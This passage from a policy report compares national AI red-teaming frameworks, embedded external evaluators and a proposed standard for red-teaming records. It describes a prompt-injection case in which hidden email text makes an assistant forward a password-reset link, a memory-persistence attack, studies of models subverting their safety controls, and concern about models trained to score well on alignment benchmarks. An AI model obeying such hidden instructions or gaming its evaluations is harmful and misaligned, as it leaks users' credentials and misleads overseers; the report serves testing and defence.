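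No risk appears in all five frameworks in the table, because California's law covers only catastrophic risks and Singapore's guide leaves out weapons and loss of control. A developer would waste its time preparing one package of evidence for all five.

The developer would do better to divide the frameworks into two groups. The UK, EU and California frameworks all cover weapons, hacking and loss of control, while those of Japan and Singapore both cover bias, privacy and malicious prompts. If 60 days of testing overlapped within each group, the developer would save 90 days in the first (2 × 60 − 3 × 10) and 40 in the second (60 − 2 × 10), for a total of 130 days out of 500.

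Even this probably overstates the saving, because it assumes the developer would otherwise run a full 100-day test for California, which prescribes no tests. A developer that has already tested for the EU mostly needs to write a summary for California.

### What evidence there is on cost

No published study seems to isolate the cost of fragmented red-teaming. To measure it, researchers would need to know what a developer spent on each framework's tests and how much of that testing repeated work already done for another framework.

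The most useful figures are for staff time. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the testing organisation Apollo Research says it will send six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, or about 500 working days. This matches the invented total above only by coincidence. The team will study whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own or their successors' safety controls. Because this is a deep investigation of one subject, it shows how much staff time serious testing takes, but not how much compliance takes.

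Developers do not always pay for outside testers' time. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit laboratory is taking no payment for its six-week pilot, although OpenAI will cover computing, equipment and workspace. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies have supplied access and tokens. METR relies on donors instead, and METR (2025) said each of its main workstreams could use about $5 million in 2026. That figure is a fundraising goal for a year's work, so little can be inferred from it about the price of a single test. Because donors fund METR's work, however, a survey of developers' bills would miss much of the real cost.

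Studies of compliance costs are too broad to show much about the cost of repeating tests. The estimates for the EU's AI Act that Yew and colleagues cite do not separate a first test from a repeat. In banking, AFME complained about duplicate tests but put no figure on them.

### Delay and scarce testers

If five authorities each wanted a 20-business-day test and one outside team ran them one after another, testing would take 100 business days, or nearly five months. Five teams could finish in 20 business days, but five qualified teams may not be available. METR lists only three model assessments dated between November 2025 and late September 2026, although it also reviews companies' own risk reports.

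Delay can also make the evidence less useful. The ITU points out that models now change weekly, so an annual certificate soon goes out of date. By the time the fifth team finished, the developer might have replaced the version the first team tested.

In late 2026, the leading developers began bringing outside evaluators into their offices, on terms that vary widely. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in analysing what happens inside models.

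| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, some internal tests and many past transcripts |
| What the company can redact | Sensitive information in categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
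| Another term on publication | The company cannot veto publication | Information from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results on models that OpenAI only uses internally |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic decides whether something falls into a redaction category. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) lists customer data and details of model architecture among the categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

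In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

These terms affect how much an authority elsewhere could reuse. When METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had a legitimate aim, which was to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster, and METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Still, a regulator who read the public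 version would have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

The evaluators cannot simply send the regulator the rest. METR has six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a code name. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its agreement does not provide for sharing them with a foreign authority.

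Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a developer that learns the questions in a test can train its next model to answer them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements do too little to protect evaluators in particular, and explores cryptography and special hardware as solutions. Until such a solution works, an evaluator has good reason to withhold its test, even from a regulator that only wants to avoid repeating it.

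### Smaller companies and narrower tests

California's legislators deliberately gave smaller firms lighter duties. A frontier developer with revenue below the $500 million threshold has to publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and not a summary of its risk assessments. A firm that builds an email assistant on another company's model is normally covered by neither California's law nor the EU's testing duty.

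The Japanese and Singaporean guides are meant for firms like this one, and the UK government also wants companies that deploy a model to test it in their own setting. The firm has fewer frameworks to deal with than the frontier developer, but also fewer people. If adapting evidence takes 10 working days for each of three countries, a firm with one safety specialist would need six weeks of that person's time, while a large developer would hardly notice the work.

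A firm that uses another company's model also depends on that supplier. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, the internal parameters that many suppliers keep secret. She also said testing a complete agent is still expensive, and testing the model alone can miss the effect of the software around it. When the supplier updates the model, the firm's old results may no longer hold, even though the firm has changed nothing. Repeating tests after updates could easily cost more than dealing with the differences between countries.

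Compliance can also take time away from other kinds of testing. If the frontier developer in the example had a budget of 500 tester-days and spent 100 on each of five frameworks, it would have none left to look for problems that no framework mentions. Reuse would free some of that time, although the developer might cut the budget instead.

Required tests may also be the wrong ones. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. A single worldwide framework would not solve this, and could make it worse by giving every developer the same test to prepare for.

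### When a second test is worth paying for

The argument for fragmentation is that different testers find different flaws, and developers partly accept it. OpenAI says outside assessors protect it against "self-confirmation". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessors can bring independent methods but cannot replace a company's own safety work.

OpenAI also plans to have METR look for misaligned behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. In the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the search will include failures that its existing tests and monitors may have missed. The company evidently thinks outsiders could add to its own checks, but its plan does not show how much a second outside team would add to the first team's work.

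Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw and each outside team has a 30% chance of finding it. If the teams work independently, a second team raises the chance that at least one finds it by 21 percentage points, to 51% (1 − 0.7²), and a third raises it by another 15, to 66% (1 − 0.7³). If all three follow the same instructions and try the same attacks, they may do little better than one. A repeat test is therefore most valuable when the second team has different skills or methods, but its results are then also hardest to compare with the first team's.

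All the teams can also miss the same flaw because they test at the same stage. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Teams from five countries could each have tested the finished model and missed the problem, so one of them would have been more useful working inside the company months earlier.

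For the developer in the example, useful repetition and duplicate work separate fairly clearly.

| Work | Is it worth repeating? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A biological weapons test by a second team with different expertise | Yes, at least once | It may find routes that the first team missed |
| A test of harmful content in Singapore's languages and context | Yes | The first test may not have covered the same content |
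| An attack on the assistant's database and filters | Yes, after a test of the model alone | It examines different parts of the system |
| The same prompts on the same model with the same settings | Once, as a check | It can reveal a faulty test, as in the institutes' 2024 maths pilot |
| The same prompts after a major update | Yes | The model has changed |
| A new description of the same test for another form | No | It produces no new evidence |

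The last row covers much of what companies do for voluntary frameworks. In the OECD's pilot of its revised Hiroshima questionnaire, one organisation answered a question about risk metrics with a general list of metrics and a reference to its published system cards, so the answer would have added little for anyone who had already read the cards.

In the earlier example, reuse within the two groups saved 130 days. The developer could use 60 of those days to have a second, independent team repeat the tests that the UK, the EU and California have in common. It would still save 70 days, and its chance of finding the flaw would rise from 30% to 51%. A third team would use up nearly all of the remaining saving. That could be worthwhile for tests related to biological weapons, where a missed flaw could kill many people, but much less so for a test of whether the assistant is rude.

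## What an interoperable and flexible red-teaming standard would need

The developer in the last example saves its 130 tester-days only if each authority or customer can understand a test done for somebody else and has reason to trust it. A technical standard could help with both. ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, are drafting one on AI red-teaming. OWASP, a non-profit group for software security, and ETSI, a European standards body, have published documents on some of the same topics.

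### The ISO/IEC draft

ISO/IEC registered its red-teaming project, TS 42119-7, on 15 April 2025. The specification will define red-teaming terms, help testers identify risks and ways to attack, and give methods for planning and running tests and reporting the findings. It will also recommend at which stages of a system's life to red-team. ISO and IEC want it to apply to every type of AI system, so the same text has to suit an email assistant and a program that looks for tumours in X-rays.

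Progress on the project is slow. In late August 2026, sixteen months after registration, the German standards body DIN's page *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* still listed it as an approved work item, a stage at which a working group is still preparing the text. Experts in AI and in software engineering share the work, and the South Korean research institute ETRI is the editor, according to Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness*.

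Part 7 will be a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing too fast for a full international standard. Its scope covers only guidance, whereas Part 2 of the same series, a general overview of AI testing from ISO/IEC (2025), also contains requirements. This matters to a regulator because a company cannot fail to comply with guidance. A company could follow half of Part 7 and still describe its test as based on it.

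ISO and IEC intend to align Part 7 "as appropriate" with ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an older series on software testing. The volume on test processes, 29119-2, separates managing a test (planning, monitoring and closing it) from running it (designing cases, setting up the environment, executing the cases and reporting incidents).

Most of a red-team test fits this scheme. For the email assistant, deciding whom to imitate is planning, sending the emails is execution, and a leaked password is an incident. Test design fits less well, because a software tester usually writes each case with an expected result before running it, while a red-teamer decides what to try next after reading the assistant's last answer. The report therefore has to include the attempts in the order they happened, since a list of planned cases would leave out most of the test.

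### Finding flaws or measuring them

It is unsettled whether red-teaming only finds flaws or also measures them. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the July guidance from the network of national institutes, describes red-team testing as probing systems "to identify vulnerabilities" and leaves it out of its advice on measurement. But Part 8 of ISO/IEC's AI testing series treats red-teaming as one way to assess the quality of text-to-text generative AI systems, and counts safety as part of quality. Part 8 builds on Part 7, and neither is finished.

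Testers work differently depending on whether they are looking for flaws or measuring how often an attack succeeds. A team looking for flaws can stop as soon as a hidden instruction in an email makes the assistant leak a password, write down how it worked and try something else. A team that is measuring has to send the same email to the same version of the assistant many times and count the leaks. It learns how often one attack works, but covers far fewer kinds of attack in the same two weeks. A standard could require every team to document its findings and make reporting success rates optional, with stricter rules for teams that do report them.

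People also disagree about whether to test the model or the whole system. Part 7's scope refers to systems, while the EU's testing duty applies to models. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) shows how the same weakness can take different forms in the two. A model that makes things up might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy and an agent might pay out the wrong refund. A standard does not have to settle the question, as long as every report identifies what the testers attacked.

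### What OWASP and ETSI add

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), released on 20 October, has eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. Its beginning and end overlap with Japan's 15 steps, and probably with whatever Part 7 will contain on planning and reporting.

Persistence is the most useful addition for testing agents. In computer security, it means keeping access after the first break-in. An attacker might get the email assistant to save a malicious instruction in its memory, so that it forwards messages to a stranger for weeks. A tester who checked only the first reply would miss this. OWASP can revise its manual without a vote by national standards bodies.

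ETSI's late-2025 standard, EN 304 223, sets baseline security requirements for organisations that build or run AI systems. It closely follows a voluntary British code (Woolslayer, 2026, *Europe's New AI Security Standard*). Developers must test a system's security before release, and operators are expected to test it again before deployment. Both must publish a policy on how outsiders can report flaws and treat a system as effectively a new release after a major update.

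ETSI encourages the use of independent testers. Woolslayer, who works for HackerOne, a company that sells red-teaming by outsiders, reads this as support for the practice. ETSI mainly adds mandatory wording on when to test, whereas Part 7 can only make recommendations. But the ETSI text covers security, so it helps little with problems such as a chatbot giving a distressed teenager bad advice.

Europe may soon have two such standards. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft AI cybersecurity standard from two other European bodies, went out for comment in May. In July, South Korea, whose own institute edits Part 7, issued a national guideline on operating AI red teams, according to MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on AI-related cyber threats, red-teaming practices* (2026). Countries that need guidance now are unlikely to wait for ISO, and they may be reluctant to change their versions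 once companies have adopted them.

### What the standard should contain

**Shared definitions** would stop people from using one word for different tests. NAAIMES explains in a footnote that it calls a single set of tasks an "evaluation", while others call that a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the testing as a whole. Countries could keep their own legal terms. Testers could report whether they had used a fixed list of attacks, people who adapted their attacks, or both, and each regulator could decide whether that was red-teaming under its own rules.

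**A common test record** would let readers work out why two results differ. In their joint tests, the institutes often had to exchange logs to do this. The record would need to include the model version, settings, access, number of attempts, scoring method and uncertainty.

NAAIMES already recommends most of these fields for automated tests, for reasons that also apply to red-teaming. Two hosting companies can offer the same model with significantly different capabilities, for example because one has compressed it to run more cheaply. Answers can also vary between runs, even at a temperature of zero. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada also recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer and state whether they were imitating a typical user or someone who rephrases a request hundreds of times.

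**A common core with local modules** would let governments share a standard without agreeing on one list of harms. The core would contain the procedure, the record and a few risks that many frameworks share, such as biological weapons and hacking. Singapore could add a module on insults in its own languages, China could add one on political content, and no one else would have to accept either. Each module would list its risks, the expertise needed to judge them and any local pass mark.

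*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from content moderation of what can happen without local knowledge. Automated systems removed images of breastfeeding that broke no rules, and Facebook failed to detect hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar. Some of the necessary experts already work with companies. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes a Microsoft alliance with universities, researchers and regional specialists.

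**Tester qualifications** matter because a red team may find nothing only because it is incompetent. CREST, the body that accredits firms for British bank tests, offers a possible model. Poireault (2026), in *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, reports that CREST added an optional module in July for penetration testers who use AI. The module does not cover red-teaming of AI systems, but it is tied to CREST's complaints and discipline processes, so CREST can act against a firm that breaks the rules.

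A similar scheme for AI red-teaming could accredit firms for their procedures and leave specialist knowledge to the modules, since someone certified in computer security may not be able to judge an insult in Tamil or instructions for making a biological virus.

**Protected handling of dangerous findings** would let testers share more than they can publish. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada distinguishes developers, who may need full details of a flaw to fix it, from trusted bodies such as governments and from the public. It suggests that testers could securely send jailbreak methods to institutes in the international network. When a set of test questions is too dangerous to share, testers could explain how they created and checked it, and perhaps supply invented examples. In practice, each record would have a public part and a restricted annex.

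An attestation, like the one a bank supervisor signs, would help an authority that is not allowed to open the annex. The signer would confirm that the logs exist, that they match the open part, and that the testers had the access they describe. The attestation would not certify that the model is safe.

**Rules for retesting** would tell everyone when an old record no longer applies. They are easiest to explain with an example.

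### A sample record

The record below is for an invented finding about the email assistant.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can a stranger use an email to obtain a user's password-reset link? |
| What the testers attacked | The whole assistant, including its filter and its tool for sending mail |
| Version and host | Assistant 3.2, with the language model of 4 November 2026, on the developer's servers |
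| Settings | Temperature 0.7; standing instructions in the sealed annex |
| Safeguards | All on, as for the public |
| Testers | Two outside specialists, whose firm the developer paid |
| Access and time | An ordinary user account for 15 working days |
| Attack | Hidden text in an email tells the assistant to forward the link |
| Search | By hand; 30 wordings failed once each and the 31st worked |
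| Attempts | 200 new attempts with the 31st wording, each in a fresh session |
| What counts as success | The link reaches an outside address without the user's approval |
| Scoring | Software checked outgoing mail; a person checked all 14 successes and 40 of the failures |
| Result | 14 of 200, or 7% (95% confidence interval: 4% to 11%) |
| Limits | English only; one email layout |
| Repair | New filter on 20 November; the same email then failed 200 times out of 200 |
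| Sealed annex | Exact emails and full logs, for the developer and named authorities |
| Attestation | None yet |

The testers did not count the first successful attempt. They had chosen its wording because it worked, so counting that attempt would have made the attack look slightly more reliable than it is.

The confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected the 7% figure. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. Another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. In the sample record, the interval covers only the variation in the assistant's responses to this one email, so it can't be used to predict how the assistant would respond to new attacks.

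A second authority could convert the result to its own rule. If it measures the chance of at least one success in 50 independent tries, the 7% success rate per try becomes about 97% (1 − 0.93⁵⁰).

The record also helps prevent overconfidence in the repair. If n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is roughly 3/n, so 200 failed attempts are consistent with a success rate of up to about 1.5%. If attackers sent that email a million times, the assistant could leak as many as 15,000 links. The new filter may also have learned to recognise only that wording.

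The 30 failed wordings are worth keeping too. The testers tried each one only once, so a wording that works 7% of the time would probably have failed. A second team could start by retrying them.

### When an old record stops counting

An update can make a record obsolete, but repeating the whole test after every small change would be very expensive. Woolslayer suggests that companies set clear triggers, including new model versions, new tools, major changes to guardrails and new tasks for agents. Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends building test suites before release that can be run again later. A standard could combine the two ideas along these lines:

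| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New colours or menus | Nothing |
| New host, or a compressed version of the model | A sample of the recorded attacks, and the rest if results differ |
| New filter or standing instructions | All recorded attacks, with new wordings |
| New tool, such as access to a calendar | All recorded attacks, plus a search for ways to misuse the tool |
| New model version | The full test |

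Rerunning recorded attacks takes little effort because software can do most of it. But the developer knows those attacks and may have trained the model to resist them. Testers could give the developer the email that worked but keep back a few variations for the retest. The developer would still have enough to diagnose the flaw, and passing the retest would be better evidence that the flaw was fixed.

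### Fixed methods or loose principles

If the standard listed 1,000 malicious emails and required 200 attempts with each, countries that followed it could compare scores immediately. But the list would soon end up in models' training data, and a good score would no longer mean much. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada thinks only withholding a large proportion of a test set can substantially reduce this problem. It also warns that overly rigid reporting could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

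A principle such as "test the system as an adversary would" could stay in a standard for twenty years, but companies could satisfy it with anything from an afternoon of prompts to a six-month investigation. The G7's Hiroshima code was similarly open-ended, so companies described their red teams in ways that outsiders could seldom compare.

One option is to update different parts of the standard at different speeds. The definitions and the fields of the record could stay the same for years, while each module could be revised yearly. Lists of attacks would stay outside the standard, where testers could update them every week, and the record would show which edition of each list they used.

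A standard also works better if it specifies how testers judge attacks but lets them choose which ones to try, much as NAAIMES advises for automated tests. For the email assistant, every team would use the same definition of a leaked link but could write whatever emails it liked.

The record lets teams replay each other's successful attacks and compare the results, but it does not make their open-ended searches comparable. If a British team finds six flaws and a Japanese team finds two, the British team may be more skilled or have had more time. An authority that wants a single number to rank models would still need a fixed test alongside the search, and would have to replace the test's questions regularly.

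### The case for waiting

Any standard would arguably be premature. The institutes agree that evaluators should test whole systems, but according to UK AISI, they had not settled on how as of early 2026. Singapore's AI Safety Institute still lists sector-specific benchmarks and reliable ways to analyse agents' logs as open problems. A standard written now could commit companies to methods that turn out to be poor and would be hard to remove once auditors, contracts and training courses depended on them.

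Zhang and colleagues worry more about how standardisation affects the people involved. Supporters of automated red-teaming want methods that work on many systems with little adaptation, so they favour predefined attacks over tactics that suit one system. Zhang and colleagues compare this to content moderation, which platforms automated to save money and handle more posts. It is still unclear whether the results improved. Moderators had to work faster without more support, and many left.

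They would use automation to generate variations on an expert's prompt or to reduce testers' exposure to disturbing material, but would leave the difficult judgements to people.

NAAIMES concedes that automating a test creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can easily score, even when that is only a proxy for what the evaluator wants to know. Software can easily check whether an assistant sent a reset link, but not whether it slowly persuaded a lonely user to stop seeing friends. A standard designed around easily scored tests could push the harder ones out of testing budgets.

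Records can be standardised before methods. Testers can record which version of a system they attacked, how often they tried and what they counted as success without agreeing on how to attack it. Computer security took much the same approach with the CVE list, which since 1999 has given publicly known software flaws a number and a short description, however people found them. Better records would also help settle arguments about method, because researchers could see which approaches find the most serious flaws.

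This reply answers the worry about poor methods better than the worry about human judgement, because a form influences the people who fill it in. If it has boxes for attempts and success rates, a tester who spends three hours getting one disturbing conversation out of a chatbot can enter only "1 of 1", which looks weak beside 14 of 200. The form should accept a single documented conversation as a complete finding, with room for the tester to explain why it matters, and ask for a rate only where repetition makes sense. Regulators would also have to resist treating records with more numbers as better.

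Waiting could also make a shared one-page record harder to introduce. South Korea, Japan and OWASP have already published their own guides, and the EU's AI Office is now reading reports under its own code. Each could adopt such a record fairly easily today, but in five years they may all have their own forms and software.

### Who should write it

ISO and IEC have the strongest claim to represent many countries. Their AI committee met in Singapore in April 2026 with more than 250 experts and representatives from over 35 countries, including China and the United States, according to Indiplomacy (2026). Few other bodies have both China and the United States working on AI testing.

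They are also slow to produce. According to ETRI, Part 2 of the AI testing series took more than five years. At that pace, Part 7 would appear in 2030. Part 2 also costs 159 Swiss francs for 34 pages. A frontier developer can easily afford that, but the price could put off a volunteer or a small firm that only wants to know which fields to fill in.

The national institutes are faster and have more relevant experience. They went from discussing good evaluation practice to publishing joint guidance in seven months. They have run the same tests in several countries and know from their own mistakes which details people forget to write down.

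Their legitimacy is weaker because the network has only ten members, and China and India are not among them. Some members also have national interests to promote. NIST (2026) said in February that the American centre, CAISI, would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. This is normal for a government body, but it gives other countries a reason to want a say before they adopt the network's documents.

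Companies know their own systems best and can move fastest. CREST, an industry body, went from a report on AI in penetration testing in March 2026 to an accreditation module in July. Developers could agree on a record even sooner, because they already hold the logs. But regulators would use that record to judge them, so developers would have an obvious interest in leaving out awkward fields, such as how many days the testers had. Cofone (2026) argues in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that AI providers are increasingly setting the standards for their own systems, in place of regulators.

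The institutes should therefore write the first version of the record, and ISO and IEC should adopt it. The timing is good because Part 7, which is meant to include procedures for documenting and reporting findings, can still be changed. Developers could try the form on real tests and point out fields that are impossible to fill in, but they should not decide which fields stay. The institutes could publish their version for free while ISO and IEC work through their own stages.

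The network would first have to take on red-teaming, and so far it has said only that it may do so later. The UK AI Security Institute expects the network will need to keep coordinating with standards bodies. An agent that reads other people's emails is an obvious target for attackers, so the network could add a red-teaming record to its planned guidance on agents instead of starting a separate project.
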